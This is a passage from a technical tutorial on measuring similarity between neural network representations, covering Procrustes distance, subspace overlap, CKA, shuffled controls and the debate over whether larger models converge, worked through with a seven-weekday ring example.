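before the alignment. Setting α to 1 gives ordinary Procrustes alignment. Setting it to 0 whitens the data fully, and the similarity becomes the average canonical correlation, which ignores any invertible linear map between the models. Models A and C in the table would then match perfectly.

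Full whitening would be as useless for the weekdays as an unrestricted linear map, because any two sets of seven centred points that span six dimensions would have a similarity of 1. Williams and colleagues recommend values of α above 0, partly because XᵀX is often singular or nearly singular.

GPT-2 XL has 1,600 coordinates and Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096, so no square W connects them directly. Adding 2,496 columns of zeros to the GPT-2 XL matrix solves this and keeps its shape the same, because its inner products don't change. The singular values of XᵀY give the same similarity without padding, since XᵀY can be rectangular.

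Another solution is to reduce both matrices to the same number of principal components, but this can discard real differences. Models A and B have a similarity of 0.77. If we keep only the first component of each and renormalise, their similarity rises to 1. Six components are enough to preserve the shape of seven points exactly. With more inputs, a study that reduces the data first should report how much variance it kept.

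### Why a true distance is useful

A metric is a distance that is zero only for equivalent objects, is the same in both directions, and satisfies the triangle inequality, meaning that going from X to Y through Z is never shorter than going directly. Linear regression doesn't give a metric because its result depends on which model is used to predict the other. Model A's activations predict all of the variance in model B's, but B's predict only 60% of the variance in A's.

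Williams and colleagues show that the Procrustes distance meets all three conditions. For the triangle inequality, let Q₁ be the best rotation from X to Z and Q₂ the best from Z to Y. Their product Q₁Q₂ is also an orthogonal matrix, so it is a permitted map from X to Y, and

‖XQ₁Q₂ − Y‖ ≤ ‖XQ₁Q₂ − ZQ₂‖ + ‖ZQ₂ − Y‖ = ‖XQ₁ − Z‖ + ‖ZQ₂ − Y‖

The last step works because applying Q₂ to both XQ₁ and Z doesn't change the distance between them. The best map from X to Y does at least as well as Q₁Q₂, so the direct distance is no greater than the sum. The proof fails for general linear maps, which can change distances. Williams and colleagues use the term "generalised shape metrics" for the distances defined by a preprocessing step and a group of distance-preserving maps.

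The angle arccos(s) is also a true distance, so two models' similarities to a third constrain their similarity to each other. If models X and Y each have a similarity of 0.95 to model Z, each is 18.2° from Z. X and Y can then be at most 36.4° apart, so their similarity is at least 0.80.

The simpler quantity 1 − s sometimes violates the triangle inequality in practice. Williams and colleagues compared recordings from 48 regions of the mouse brain and found at least one violation for 17 of the 1,128 pairs of regions. RSA with Spearman's correlation produced violations for 14 pairs. Among image classifiers from a large public collection, 1 − s produced violations for about 10% of 100,000 sampled pairs at the networks' first layer. These violations matter most for methods such as clustering, which assume that two objects close to a third are also fairly close to each other. In the brain data,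 replacing 1 − s with the angle changed which regions clustered together.

With a true distance, researchers can also study many networks at once. Williams and colleagues represented each of 2,000 image classifiers as a point in a Euclidean space of about 20 dimensions, approximately preserving the angles between them. They could predict the classifiers' test accuracy moderately well from these points, even when they used only the first layer.

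### What similar shapes imply about decoding

Researchers often want to know whether a concept is easy to read out from a model's activations, for example whether a linear readout can tell weekdays from weekend days. In *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) connect this question to the shape of the representations. They assign a target number to every input, fit the best linear readout for each of two networks, and compare the networks' predictions, averaging the result over random targets.

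When a readout has a penalty on large weights, its predictions for a target vector z are proportional to XXᵀz, so they depend on X only through the Gram matrix XXᵀ. CKA is the average agreement between the two networks on these predictions, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

Procrustes similarity puts limits on the average squared difference between the predictions. With Gram matrices scaled to have a trace of 1, the bounds that Harvey and colleagues prove become

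4(1 − s)²/R ≤ average squared difference ≤ 4(1 − s²)/R

R is the participation ratio of the difference between the Gram matrices, computed from the absolute values of its eigenvalues. R is at least 2 when the matrices differ. At a similarity of 0.99, the upper bound is 2% of its value at a similarity of 0, so nearly identical shapes guarantee nearly identical predictions on average.

The converse fails when R is large. Suppose two models each have half their variance along one shared pattern and the other half spread evenly over 250 weak patterns that they don't share. Their Procrustes similarity is 0.5, but their CKA is 0.996 and the average squared difference between their predictions is 0.002. The penalty keeps the readouts from making much use of the weak patterns, so those patterns barely affect the average. A concept that depends on them could still be readable in one model and absent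 from the other. A low Procrustes similarity also doesn't show that two networks compute differently. Harvey and colleagues cite earlier work on recurrent networks that solved the same task with similar dynamics despite different geometry.

These bounds concern readouts fitted separately for each network. We can also ask what happens when we train a readout with weights w on X, then apply it to Y after rotating Y into X's coordinates. By a standard inequality for matrix norms,

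‖Xw − YWᵀw‖ ≤ ‖X − YWᵀ‖ ‖w‖

The total difference in predictions is therefore at most the Procrustes distance multiplied by the length of w. A readout for a concept along a strong direction needs only small weights, so a small distance guarantees that it transfers well on the inputs used in the fit. If the concept lies along a weak direction, the readout needs large weights, and the predictions can differ a lot even when the overall shapes are almost the same.

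## What does it mean when the two measures disagree?

Two representations in the same coordinate system can have an overlap of 1 and a Procrustes similarity of 0, or the reverse, even with only seven points in four dimensions.

### Three rings compared with one

Place the days evenly on a circle, numbered from j = 0 for Sunday to j = 6 for Saturday. With θ = 2πj/7, day j of the original ring X sits at (cos θ, sin θ, 0, 0). We compare X with three other rings:

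- the turned ring, which gives X a quarter turn in its own plane: (−sin θ, cos θ, 0, 0)
- the moved ring, which lies in the plane of the other two axes: (0, 0, cos θ, sin θ)
- the doubled ring, which puts day j at step 2j of the original circle: (cos 2θ, sin 2θ, 0, 0)

The order around the doubled ring is Sunday, Thursday, Monday, Friday, Tuesday, Saturday, Wednesday. Each of the seven original places still holds exactly one day, so without labels the doubled ring and X are the same seven dots.

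To compute the overlap, we use the first two axes as a basis for X's plane. The turned and doubled rings have the same basis, so Q_AᵀQ_B is the identity, with singular values 1 and 1, and the overlap is (1 + 1)/2 = 1. The moved ring's basis is perpendicular to X's, so Q_AᵀQ_B and the overlap are both zero.

All four rings are already centred for the Procrustes similarity, and the squared entries of each ring sum to 7. After normalisation, each entry of XᵀY is the average, over the seven days, of one coordinate of X times one coordinate of Y. Both cos²θ and sin²θ average 0.5, and cos θ sin θ averages 0.

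For the turned ring, the nonzero part of XᵀY is therefore a 2 × 2 block with rows (0, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0). Its singular values are 0.5 and 0.5, which sum to a similarity of 1. The moved ring has the same singular values, but its nonzero entries are in different columns. For the doubled ring, the first entry is the average of cos θ cos 2θ, which equals half the average of cos 3θ + cos θ. Both terms average to zero over the seven days. The other three entries are zero for the same reason, so XᵀY and the similarity are both zero.

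People often report a third measure, the cosine between matching points. It is 0 for every day on both the turned ring and the moved ring. On the doubled ring it equals cos θ, which runs from 1 for Sunday down to −0.90 for Wednesday and Thursday. The average cosine is 0 in all three comparisons, so it can't be used to distinguish them.

### What happens to a readout

Now suppose we have built a linear readout for the weekend on X. It measures how far a point lies along the direction midway between Saturday and Sunday. Those two days score 0.90, Monday and Friday score 0.22, and the rest score below zero, so a threshold of 0.5 picks out the weekend. If we apply the same readout to the other rings without changing it, it fails on all of them:

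| Ring compared with X | Overlap | Average matched cosine | Procrustes similarity | Days the fixed readout picks | Days it picks after the best rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turned | 1 | 0 | 1 | Thursday, Friday | Saturday, Sunday |
| Moved | 0 | 0 | 1 | none | Saturday, Sunday |
| Doubled | 1 | 0 | 0 | Sunday, Wednesday | no rotation works |

On the doubled ring, Wednesday sits between Saturday and Sunday, so no straight line separates the weekend from the other five days, and a new linear readout trained to do so would fail too. A linear readout for any single day still works, because each day is a corner of a regular heptagon. A Procrustes similarity of 0 therefore doesn't mean that the second representation lacks the concept, or even that the two representations are unrelated. Doubling each day's angle in X gives the doubled ring exactly, but this mapping isn't linear.

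The turned ring is the easier case to misread, because both scores are 1 even though the readout labels Thursday and Friday as the weekend. These scores show that the two representations lie in the same plane and have the same shape, but not how far one is turned within that plane. To find out, we have to look at the fitted rotation, the matched cosines, or whether a readout transfers.

*Fair Fact-Checking* reports a readout that failed until a rotation was applied. The readout is the language model's own output layer, which scores a claim by how much higher it rates the answer "true" than "false". For Arabic claims, Llama-3B's AUROC (the chance that a random true claim outscores a random false one) was 0.523, hardly better than guessing. A new linear classifier trained on the activations reached 0.871, so the activations did contain information that separates true claims from false ones.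 *Fair Fact-Checking* then fitted a shift and a rotation from Arabic to English at three layers, using 750 claims in both languages, and the model's AUROC on 750 other claims rose to 0.841.

That is the largest kind of gain in the study. Averaged over eight models and seven languages, the AUROC rose from 0.820 to 0.853, while a rotation fitted on scrambled pairs of claims lowered it to 0.621. The rotation doesn't explain the whole gain, though. The shift alone produced 43% of the average gain, because later, nonlinear layers process the corrected activations. A successful rotation is also consistent with both the turned ring and the moved ring. Only measuring the overlap between the two languages' truth subspaces could distinguish those two explanations.

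### Why neither score can replace the other

Rearranging the points within their plane changes the similarity but not the overlap, as swapping Tuesday and Friday did. Rotating one whole representation can change the overlap without affecting the similarity. For example, tilting both axes of X's plane by an angle φ towards the other two dimensions gives an overlap of cos²φ, which falls from 1 to 0 as φ increases from 0 to 90°, while the similarity stays at 1.

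High overlap with low similarity supports the claim that both conditions encode the information in much the same subspace. For example, deleting X's plane would also delete the weekdays from the doubled ring. But this result gives no reason to expect findings about the arrangement in one condition to hold in the other.

Low overlap with high similarity means that one network has two copies of an arrangement in separate directions, which helps if it has to represent two days at once. If it adds a point on X to a point on the moved ring, each day keeps its own two coordinates, whereas adding two points in the same plane mixes them. *Semi-orthogonal subspaces for value mediate a tradeoff between binding and generalization*, a neuroscience paper about two offers shown side by side, analyzes this for two values, each encoded along one direction. Without noise, a linear decoder can recover both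 values unless the directions are parallel, but noise adds error, which shrinks as the directions approach a right angle.

A readout for one copy doesn't work on the other. *Transformations of the spatial activity manifold convey aversive information in CA3* reports a similar result in recordings from an animal's hippocampus, where a position decoder trained on one session generally did poorly on another, although the activity kept its ring-like shape. But only some of the recorded axons were the same from session to session, so part of the failure comes from a change of coordinates, as between two separate models.

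When both scores are low, the most likely mistake is in the subspace estimates. If the estimated subspace for one condition doesn't capture the concept, both measures are comparing the wrong points.

### Reporting both measures on the same points

The simplest way to combine the measures is to compute both, plus the angle of the fitted rotation, on the same set of points. Piwek, Stokes and Summerfield (2023) did this in *A recurrent neural network model of prefrontal brain activity*. They trained 30 small recurrent networks to remember two colours shown at two locations. A cue then indicated the location whose colour the network had to report after a further delay. Each location's colours formed a ring in the network's activity, and they compared these rings.

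Before the cue, the planes of the two rings were at about 90° to each other, and the alignment index (the variance-weighted version of overlap) was 0.26. After the cue, the average angle was 5.7° and the index was 0.63. Piwek and colleagues then brought the two planes together and found the rotation that best mapped one location's colours onto the other's. It averaged 1.7°, which rules out one ring being turned relative to the other. A classifier trained on colours at one location could also decode them at the other.

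Piwek and colleagues measured the plane angle after reducing the activity to three dimensions, where any two planes through the origin share a line. Even planes at 90° then have principal angles of 0° and 90°, which gives an overlap of 0.5, the lowest possible in three dimensions. The index used more of the activity's dimensions, so its value of 0.26 is better evidence that the planes were separate. For the same reason, the index of 0.63 after the cue suggests that the planes were less closely aligned than the angle of 5.7° implies.

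### Running Procrustes inside a subspace

A second procedure first reduces each representation to a subspace, then aligns the points within the two subspaces. This keeps unrelated variation out of the fit and gives both sets of points the same number of coordinates. It also discards the subspaces' positions, so the overlap must be computed from the bases before the reduction, which is possible only if the two representations share coordinates.

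When Chericoni and colleagues fitted linear maps between their hippocampal subspaces, the map from the player's own position to that of the prey the player wasn't chasing explained 24% of the variance at held-out locations. Their left–right classifier came out reversed for the same pair of subspaces. Rotating a ring by half a turn would produce both results, because the original and rotated rings are linearly related but a left–right readout fitted to one gives reversed answers on the other.

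Only the shape comparison is available between separate models. In *Alignment among Language, Vision and Action Representations*, Milano and Nolfi (2026) asked whether a network that learns instructions only by acting on them arranges them like a network that learns from text. They trained ten small agents to follow 108 instructions, such as "pick up the blue key", by imitating a demonstrator in BabyAI, a simulated grid of rooms and objects. The agents started from word vectors with no prior meaning. Milano and Nolfi then compared each agent's 128-number vector for every instruction with vectors from three text-only GPT-type models (Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek), from BERT, and from CLIP and BLIP, which learn from captioned images.

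They used two scores. One was the share of each instruction's 15 nearest neighbours that the two models had in common. The other was the Procrustes disparity, the squared mismatch that remains after alignment, for which they first used principal components to cut the larger representation down to the size of the smaller. The two scores disagree about BLIP:

| Compared with the action network | Shared neighbours out of 15 | Procrustes disparity |
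|---|---|---|
| Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek | 68–70% | about 0.75–0.80 |
| BLIP | 66% | above 0.85 |
| BERT | 35% | above 0.85 |
| CLIP | 31% | close to 1 |
| Random vectors | 13% | 1 (baseline) |

Milano and Nolfi interpret the results as robust alignment between language, vision and action, but the Procrustes disparities are weak evidence for this. If a disparity is the unexplained share of variance, 1 − s², as a baseline of 1 suggests, even the best text models have a Procrustes similarity (s) of only 0.45 to 0.50 with the action network. Milano and Nolfi tested the neighbour scores against 1,000 shuffles of the sentence pairing, but they report no such test for the disparities.

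The makeup of the instructions could explain why models share nearest neighbours but fit poorly under Procrustes alignment. The 108 sentences combine six verb phrases, three objects and six colours, so each sentence shares its verb phrase with 17 others. Suppose two models both group the sentences by verb phrase and agree on nothing else. On average, they would share 88% (15/17) of their 15 nearest neighbours, but they would agree on the single nearest neighbour only 6% (1/17) of the time. The action network agreed with the text models on the single nearest neighbour 4–5% of the time, and with BLIP 7% of the time. A shared coarse grouping could therefore account for most of the agreement. Most of the distances within groups could still differ, and a Procrustes fit counts those differences as mismatch.

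### Fitting the rotation on neutral items

To measure overlap between two separate models, we first need a map between their coordinates. If we fit a rotation on the weekdays themselves and the two rings have the same shape, the rotation will always carry one plane onto the other, so the overlap will be 1 whatever the models are like. The third procedure avoids this by fitting the rotation on other items, then applying it to a concept left out of the fit.

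Fitting the rotation on other words shows where the concept lies relative to everything else, which neither measure shows on its own. Suppose two models arrange thousands of common nouns identically across all four dimensions, but the weekdays form X in one model and the moved ring in the other. A rotation fitted on the nouns will leave the axes unchanged. The held-out weekdays then have an overlap of 0 and a Procrustes similarity of 1. The low overlap now means that the two models place the same ring differently relative to the rest of their vocabulary.

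*Conserved structures of neural activity in sensorimotor cortex of freely moving rats* uses the same separation for brain recordings. It divides six behaviours into two sets, aligns two recording sessions on the first set, and trains and tests a classifier on the second. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* fits a rotation between language models using 6,000 words and tests it on 300 others.

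The neutral items determine the rotation only along the directions they span. *Fair Fact-Checking* used 750 claims for activations with at least 3,072 coordinates, so the rotation was undetermined in most directions. This was harmless in that case because those directions accounted for at most 1.7% of a held-out activation. But if a concept lay mainly outside the span of the neutral items, the rotation would map it to an arbitrary direction, and its low overlap would not be evidence about the models.

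It is also hard to know which items are neutral. Researchers who align word vectors from different periods to track changes in meaning face the same problem. *Dynamics of Meaning* (2026) fits the rotation on 210 Sinhala words whose written form stayed the same across centuries, though a word can keep its spelling and change its meaning. *AETAS* (2025), a study of legal history, fits it on the entire shared vocabulary, then again on the 1,000 words that moved least. The rankings of semantic change from the two fits had a correlation of 0.83. *AETAS* treats the second fit only as a robustness check, because the choice of stable words depends on the first alignment.

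### Does a second language change a model's English concepts?

Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) make the most carefully controlled use of held-out concepts in *Double Trouble*. They trained 40 language models of 310 million parameters with the same architecture, tokeniser and training recipe. Some learned only English, and others learned English plus one of eight other languages. For each pair of models, they fitted a rotation on 3,000 common English words. They then compared where 1,000 other English concepts fell along 50 contrasts, such as whether "wedding dress" is nearer the red end of a red–white contrast in a model that has also learned Chinese.

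In each model, u is the unit vector that points from one end of a contrast to the other, and x is a concept's activation. The disagreement between models A and B on that contrast is the average over concepts of

|x_A · u_A − x_B · u_B|

Mukherjee and colleagues subtracted the average disagreement between English-only models that differed only in their random seed. What remains is the excess that they attribute to the second language:

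| What the two models had in common | English documents | Median excess | Disagreement between seeds | Excess relative to seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 steps of English training | same | 0.16 | 2.26 | 7% |
| 1,500 steps of English training | different | 0.18 | 2.26 | 8% |
| 3,000 training steps in total | same | 0.53 | 3.20 | 17% |
| 3,000 training steps in total | different | 0.32 | 3.20 | 10% |

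The excess was positive for all eight languages in all four comparisons. On average, it was largest in the middle layers, and it was almost absent from each token's starting vector. The same concept could move towards opposite ends of a contrast depending on which language the model had learned.

But the effect is small compared with the variation between seeds. In the first two rows it is no larger than the standard deviation among the seed comparisons (0.18), which come from only three distinct pairs of models. The positive results also aren't independent, because the eight languages share English-only reference models. Each bilingual condition had only one seed.

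Training length also complicates the comparison, because disagreement between seeds grows from 2.26 at 1,500 steps to 3.20 at 3,000. In the first two rows, the bilingual model trained for twice as long as the English-only models behind the baseline, which could account for some of the excess. In the last two rows, total training length is the same, but the bilingual model has seen half as much English. No design can match both total training and the amount of English, so the evidence is that the excess appears in both comparisons.

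Mukherjee and colleagues ran the same test on 100 words for body parts and other physical things, for which one would expect culture to matter less. The average excess was 0.48, compared with 0.39 for the main concepts. They conclude that the second language changes English representations in general, not just those of culturally loaded concepts.

The fitted rotation W has no effect on this score. Aligning model A replaces x_A with x_A W and u_A with u_A W, and since WWᵀ is the identity, (x_A W) · (u_A W) = x_A · u_A. Consistent with this, fitting the rotation on the starting vectors or on the activations in later layers gave the same average excess, 0.386, with the same standard deviation. The difference would therefore remain after any rotation, including a random one. The score compares how each model arranges its own concepts, so it measures shape on held-out items.

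A small change would test for shared directions. One could project model A's rotated concepts onto model B's own contrast, using x_A W · u_B, or take the cosine between u_A W and u_B. W doesn't cancel in either expression, so the result would depend on whether the rotation learned from common words also aligns model A's contrast between red and white with model B's.

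## When does a high score mean little?

Two unrelated sets of seven random vectors, each with 4,096 coordinates, have a Procrustes similarity of about 0.9996. The weekday matrix for Llama-3.1-8B is the same size. A similarity near 1 is therefore evidence of a shared shape only if unrelated or mismatched points would have scored lower.

### Seven points in 4,096 dimensions

If every coordinate is drawn independently from a normal distribution with variance 1/4,096, each vector has a squared length close to 1 (standard deviation 0.02), and any two vectors have an inner product close to 0 (standard deviation 0.016), so the Gram matrix is almost the identity. After centring, its diagonal entries are close to 6/7 and all the others are close to −1/7. A second random set has almost the same Gram matrix. Because a rotation can match two sets exactly when their Gram matrices are equal, it can match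 these two random sets almost exactly.

The score is correct because the two sets have the same shape. The distances within each set differ by only about 1%, so both are nearly regular simplexes, the seven-point counterpart of an equilateral triangle. But all the corners of a regular simplex are interchangeable, so this shape can't show which point is Monday.

To test whether a high score depends on pairing the rows correctly, we can run a shuffled control, in which we shuffle the rows of one matrix, refit the rotation and recompute the score. For the simplex, the shuffled score is also about 0.9996 because reordering the corners leaves the Gram matrix unchanged, so the high score doesn't depend on the true pairing. The pairing does matter for the regular weekday ring, where swapping just Tuesday and Friday lowers the similarity from 1 to 0.543.

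For CKA, the average over all shuffles has an exact formula, which Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) give in *From Plato to Aristotle*:

average shuffled CKA = √(R_X R_Y) / (N − 1)

R_X and R_Y are the participation ratios of the two centred Gram matrices. A seven-point simplex has a ratio of 6, so its average is 6/6, or 1. A regular ring has a ratio of 2, so its average is 2/6, or 0.33.

Adding inputs lowers the chance scores, but slowly. For unrelated random data that varies equally in all 4,096 dimensions, they are approximately:

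| Number of inputs | Procrustes similarity | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.9996 | 0.998 |
| 1,024 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| 4,096 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 40,960 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| 409,600 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

Real activations vary mostly along fewer directions, so their chance scores are usually lower. Shuffling the actual data accounts for this without a formula.

With very few concepts, a shuffled control has little power. Seven days have 5,040 possible orderings, of which 14 leave a perfectly regular ring unchanged, so the smallest possible p-value for such a ring is 14/5,040, or about 0.003. Four concepts have 24 orderings, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/24, or about 0.04.

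The shuffle also has to preserve any group structure in the data, as Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) point out in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. Suppose the rows are 140 activations, one for each of seven days in each of 20 sentence templates. Shuffling all 140 rows breaks the match between both templates and days, so the true pairing could score higher than the shuffled ones because of the templates alone. To test whether the days match, we should shuffle only the seven day labels and keep the templates matched.

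### Testing the map on a concept left out

A leave-one-out test checks whether the map predicts anything. We fit the rotation on six days, apply it to the seventh, and compare the result with the seventh day in the other model. On a regular ring, six days fix both the plane and the orientation, so the rotation maps the seventh onto its counterpart. If the vectors are random instead, the seventh lies almost entirely outside the span of the other six. The rotation then sends it in an arbitrary direction, and its cosine with its counterpart is close to zero.

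In *Interpretation as Linear Transformation*, Amornbunchornvej (2025) wrote fifteen pairs of sentences that express similar ideas in the language of a philosopher and of an engineer. He converted them to vectors of length 1 in 384 dimensions with one sentence encoder, then fitted a rotation from the philosopher's sentences to the engineer's. The average distance between a rotated sentence and its partner was 0.25. This is weak evidence that the two sets share a structure, because an uncentred fit to fifteen pairs of unrelated random unit vectors in 384 dimensions would leave an average distance of only about 0.14.

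His main test measured how much of each rotated sentence fell outside the subspace spanned by the engineer's sentences. When testing a paired sentence, he left its partner out of that subspace, since including it would have made the result trivially good. On average, 73.6% of the squared length of paired sentences fell outside, compared with 83.0% for philosophical jargon with no engineering partner. In the opposite direction, the figures were 73.2% and 87.1%. He concludes that the translation preserves shared concepts better than jargon.

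However, Amornbunchornvej describes a single rotation fitted on all fifteen pairs, so each concept left out of the subspace was still used to fit the rotation. The jargon figure also does not depend on the content of the engineer's sentences. When fifteen independent vectors determine the fit, the best rotation maps the span of the philosopher's sentences exactly onto the span of the engineer's, and everything perpendicular to the first span onto what is perpendicular to the second. The share of a jargon sentence that ends up outside the engineer's subspace is therefore the share that was already outside the span of the philosopher's fifteen sentences. Replacing the engineer's sentences with fifteen recipes would give the same 83.0%. Amornbunchornvej presents the result as an illustration and acknowledges that he did not compare it with random pairings.

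### Limited samples and noisy averages

A thousand sentences are only a sample of the inputs a model can receive, unlike the seven weekdays, which are a complete set. *Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples* (Pospisil, Larsen and colleagues, 2023) examines how well a sample estimates the shape distance over all inputs. The usual method computes the distance on the sample as if it were the whole population. This makes networks look more alike than they are because the rotation has many free parameters and fits coincidences in the sample, as it does with random vectors.

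The similarity estimate is biased upward because it sums the singular values of XᵀY. Chance correlations between the columns of X and Y produce singular values above zero, and since none can be negative, they don't cancel in the sum. The estimate also varies little from one sample to the next, so two halves of a dataset can give similar estimates that are both much too high.

Pospisil and colleagues prove that, with N inputs, the error in the squared distance, divided by the number of dimensions D, is at most of order D/√N, ignoring logarithmic factors. They also construct a case in which it is of order √(D/N). Halving the error therefore takes four times as many inputs. If the number of dimensions doubles, keeping the error the same takes between two and four times as many inputs. Their alternative estimator approximates the sum of the singular values by a weighted sum of quantities that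 can be estimated from a sample without bias. It lets the user choose how much bias to accept for less variance and gives an approximate confidence interval.

Noise in each point creates a related problem, even when the list of concepts is complete. If we estimate each day's position by averaging too few sentences, leftover context adds a random offset to each average. In thousands of dimensions, these offsets are nearly perpendicular to one another, so they push any arrangement towards a simplex.

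The weekday ring and the doubled ring have a Procrustes similarity of 0. If the offsets have the same total variance as the rings, the similarity rises to 0.83 and CKA rises from 0 to 0.50. The shuffled control reveals the problem. Each noisy ring has a participation ratio of 4, which gives an average shuffled CKA of 0.67, higher than the 0.50 for the true pairing. Averaging more sentences per day reduces the offsets directly.

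### When a few directions dominate

Activations in language models tend to cluster in a narrow cone. *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts* (Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal, 2026) cites earlier work that traced this to a few outlier dimensions with unusually large variance, often linked to token frequency. CKA and Procrustes similarity both give high-variance directions more weight, so one such dimension can determine the score.

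Suppose two models each encode the frequency of each weekday name along one direction, which accounts for 90% of the variance. The remaining 10% forms the ring in one model and the doubled ring in the other. If frequency is uncorrelated with position on either ring, the Procrustes similarity is 0.90 and CKA is 0.994, even though the calendar arrangements have nothing in common.

A shuffled control doesn't help here, because shuffling also breaks the match in word frequency. The average CKA falls to 0.20, and the true pairing is highly significant, but only as evidence about word frequency. It is just as easy to miss structure that the models share. If the two models have identical rings but each also has an unrelated pattern that takes up 90% of the variance, the similarity is 0.10 and CKA is 0.006.

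Removing the strongest component from each matrix and recomputing the score shows how much the score depends on that component. Restricting the comparison to a separately estimated concept subspace is better when one is available. Rescaling every coordinate to unit variance also reduces the influence of an outlier coordinate, but it makes the score depend on the coordinate system, so two models that differ only by a rotation may no longer match perfectly.

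### Are larger models converging?

These problems are central to a dispute about whether neural networks become more alike as they improve. In 2024, Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed that networks trained with different data, objectives and even kinds of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which they called the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. For their main evidence, they gave images to vision models and the images' captions to language models, then measured what share of each image-caption pair's nearest neighbours the two models had in common. The overlap was higher for more capable language models.

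Gröger and colleagues repeated the analysis with 1,024 image–caption pairs and 204 combinations of a language model and a vision model. They identified two reasons why larger models might score higher by chance. Wider models have more dimensions relative to the number of inputs (the ratio ran from 0.19 to 8), which raises the CKA and Procrustes similarity expected by chance. Deeper models have more layers, and researchers usually report the best score over all pairs of layers, so a high score is more likely to arise by chance.

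Their correction is a shuffled control that includes the search over layers. They scramble the pairing between images and captions, using the same order for every layer, and record the highest score over all layer pairs. Repeating this gives a threshold τ that chance exceeds only 5% of the time. The calibrated score is

(score − τ) / (1 − τ)

or 0 if the score is below τ. A raw score of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50 becomes 0.20.

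They then measured how strongly each score was correlated with the language models' capability:

| Measure | Correlation before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

If two models each pick an item's ten nearest neighbours from 1,023 candidates, about 1% of their picks would match by chance, whatever the models' width, so calibration changes neighbour-overlap scores little. A version of CKA that focuses on the distances between nearby items showed no alignment after calibration. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models are converging on which items are neighbours but not on the distances between them, and call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. They present it as a refinement of the original claim, since models that agreed on all distances would also agree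 on neighbours.

Shi and colleagues reply that the calibration itself can remove a real trend. The highest shuffled score tends to come from the layers with the highest effective dimension, which may not be the layers that match best. Suppose one pair of layers scores 0.50 with a chance level of 0.10, and another scores 0.45 with a chance level of 0.40. If the chance level is used as the threshold, the first pair alone has a calibrated score of 0.44. Calibrating the maximum over both pairs compares the first pair's score of 0.50 with the second pair's chance level of 0.40, which gives 0.17. If the highest chance level grows with model size faster than the best match does, the calibrated score falls even though the match is improving.

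In the original LLaMA family, calibration changed the trend from 0.68 to −0.85, and Shi and colleagues could predict this drop from properties of the individual models. When they fixed the layer in advance, at middle depth or at the end, and used the original study's preprocessing, the trend in calibrated CKA kept its sign. Gröger and colleagues' method is still sound for testing whether a maximum is above chance. It is less suitable for comparing the size of the effect between models, so convergence in overall shape remains an open question.

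*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects to the contrast between local and global measures. Nearest-neighbour overlap measures which items are related, while CKA measures how strongly they are related, so the two differ in more than scale. The paper introduces a global measure of which items are related. It connects all the items in each model with the shortest possible set of links, called a minimum spanning tree, and counts the links that two models share. After calibration, all 204 model pairs shared significantly more links than expected by chance, and the overlap generally grew with model size.

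Shi and colleagues then gave less credit to shared links and shared neighbours whose lengths differed between the models. At a setting where a mismatch of about 10% cuts the credit to 37%, the neighbour score kept 39% of its value and the tree score kept 35%. Both scores also showed a weaker trend with model size. These results support the view that distances agree less than relations do. They are weaker evidence for global agreement, because about 88% of the shared tree links joined an item to its nearest neighbour, and every minimum spanning tree contains those links. The other shared links were more common than expected by chance but had no established trend with model size.

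The neighbour result also depends on dataset size. Koepke and colleagues, in *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), found that the overlap falls sharply on larger sets of images unless the number of neighbours grows in proportion. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of this drop to scale. An item's ten nearest neighbours among a million are much closer to it than its ten nearest among a thousand, so the test requires finer agreement.

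### Weaker agreement close up

Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion to Gröger and colleagues. They compared 16 language models using a version of representational similarity analysis that can give more weight to nearby pairs of sentences. With all pairs weighted equally, the models' distances had a rank correlation of about 0.53. The correlation fell to about 0.31 when they kept only pairs among each sentence's nearest 20%, and to about 0.10 when they kept only the nearest 0.5%.

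The two findings are compatible. Wu and Khosla measured how well models agree at each scale, while Gröger and colleagues measured whether agreement grows with capability. Neighbourhoods could match poorly between models and still match better as the models become more capable.

The figure of 0.10 should be compared with its chance level, which is about −0.6 because of how Wu and Khosla selected pairs of sentences. They kept a pair if its sentences were neighbours in *either* model. If the two models were unrelated, about half the pairs would be close in the first and at a random distance in the second, and the other half would be the reverse. A value of 0.10 is therefore well above chance, and part of the gap between 0.10 and 0.53 comes from the selection. It doesn't explain the whole gap, because they found the same pattern with smooth weights based on the product of closeness in both models,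 for which the chance level is zero. But nearby pairs also have similar distances, so even small errors can change their order.

Their other experiments show how much agreement remains when the meaning changes. They compared distances between ordinary sentences in one model with distances involving altered versions in a second model. Reversing who did what ("The doctor advised the president") barely lowered the score. Changing negation, as from "nobody" to "a person", lowered it from 0.43 to 0.18. When both models were given lists of made-up words, the correlation was still 0.31. A moderately high score on natural text therefore can't be taken as agreement about meaning without comparisons like these.

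### Which inner product?

Angles, subspace overlap and Procrustes similarity all change if we stretch the axes. The directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but stretching the first axis by a factor of three turns them into (3, 1) and (3, −1), which have a cosine of 0.8. The overlap of the two lines therefore rises from 0 to 0.64. The same stretch turns the weekday ring into an ellipse whose Procrustes similarity to the original is 0.89.

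As Park and colleagues noted, the last step of a language model doesn't rule out such a stretch. The model scores each possible next token by taking the inner product of the final activation x with that token's vector g, called its unembedding vector. For any invertible matrix A, replacing every x with Ax and every g with (A⁻¹)ᵀg leaves all the scores the same. The normalisation layers may remove this freedom, but Park and colleagues looked for an inner product that doesn't depend on the choice of A.

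They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary without changing the other, as with a word's gender and its language. A *causal inner product* is one that makes the directions of separable concepts perpendicular. Their estimate uses Σ, the covariance of the unembedding vectors over the vocabulary. For two directions u and v in the space of unembedding vectors, it is

uᵀΣ⁻¹v

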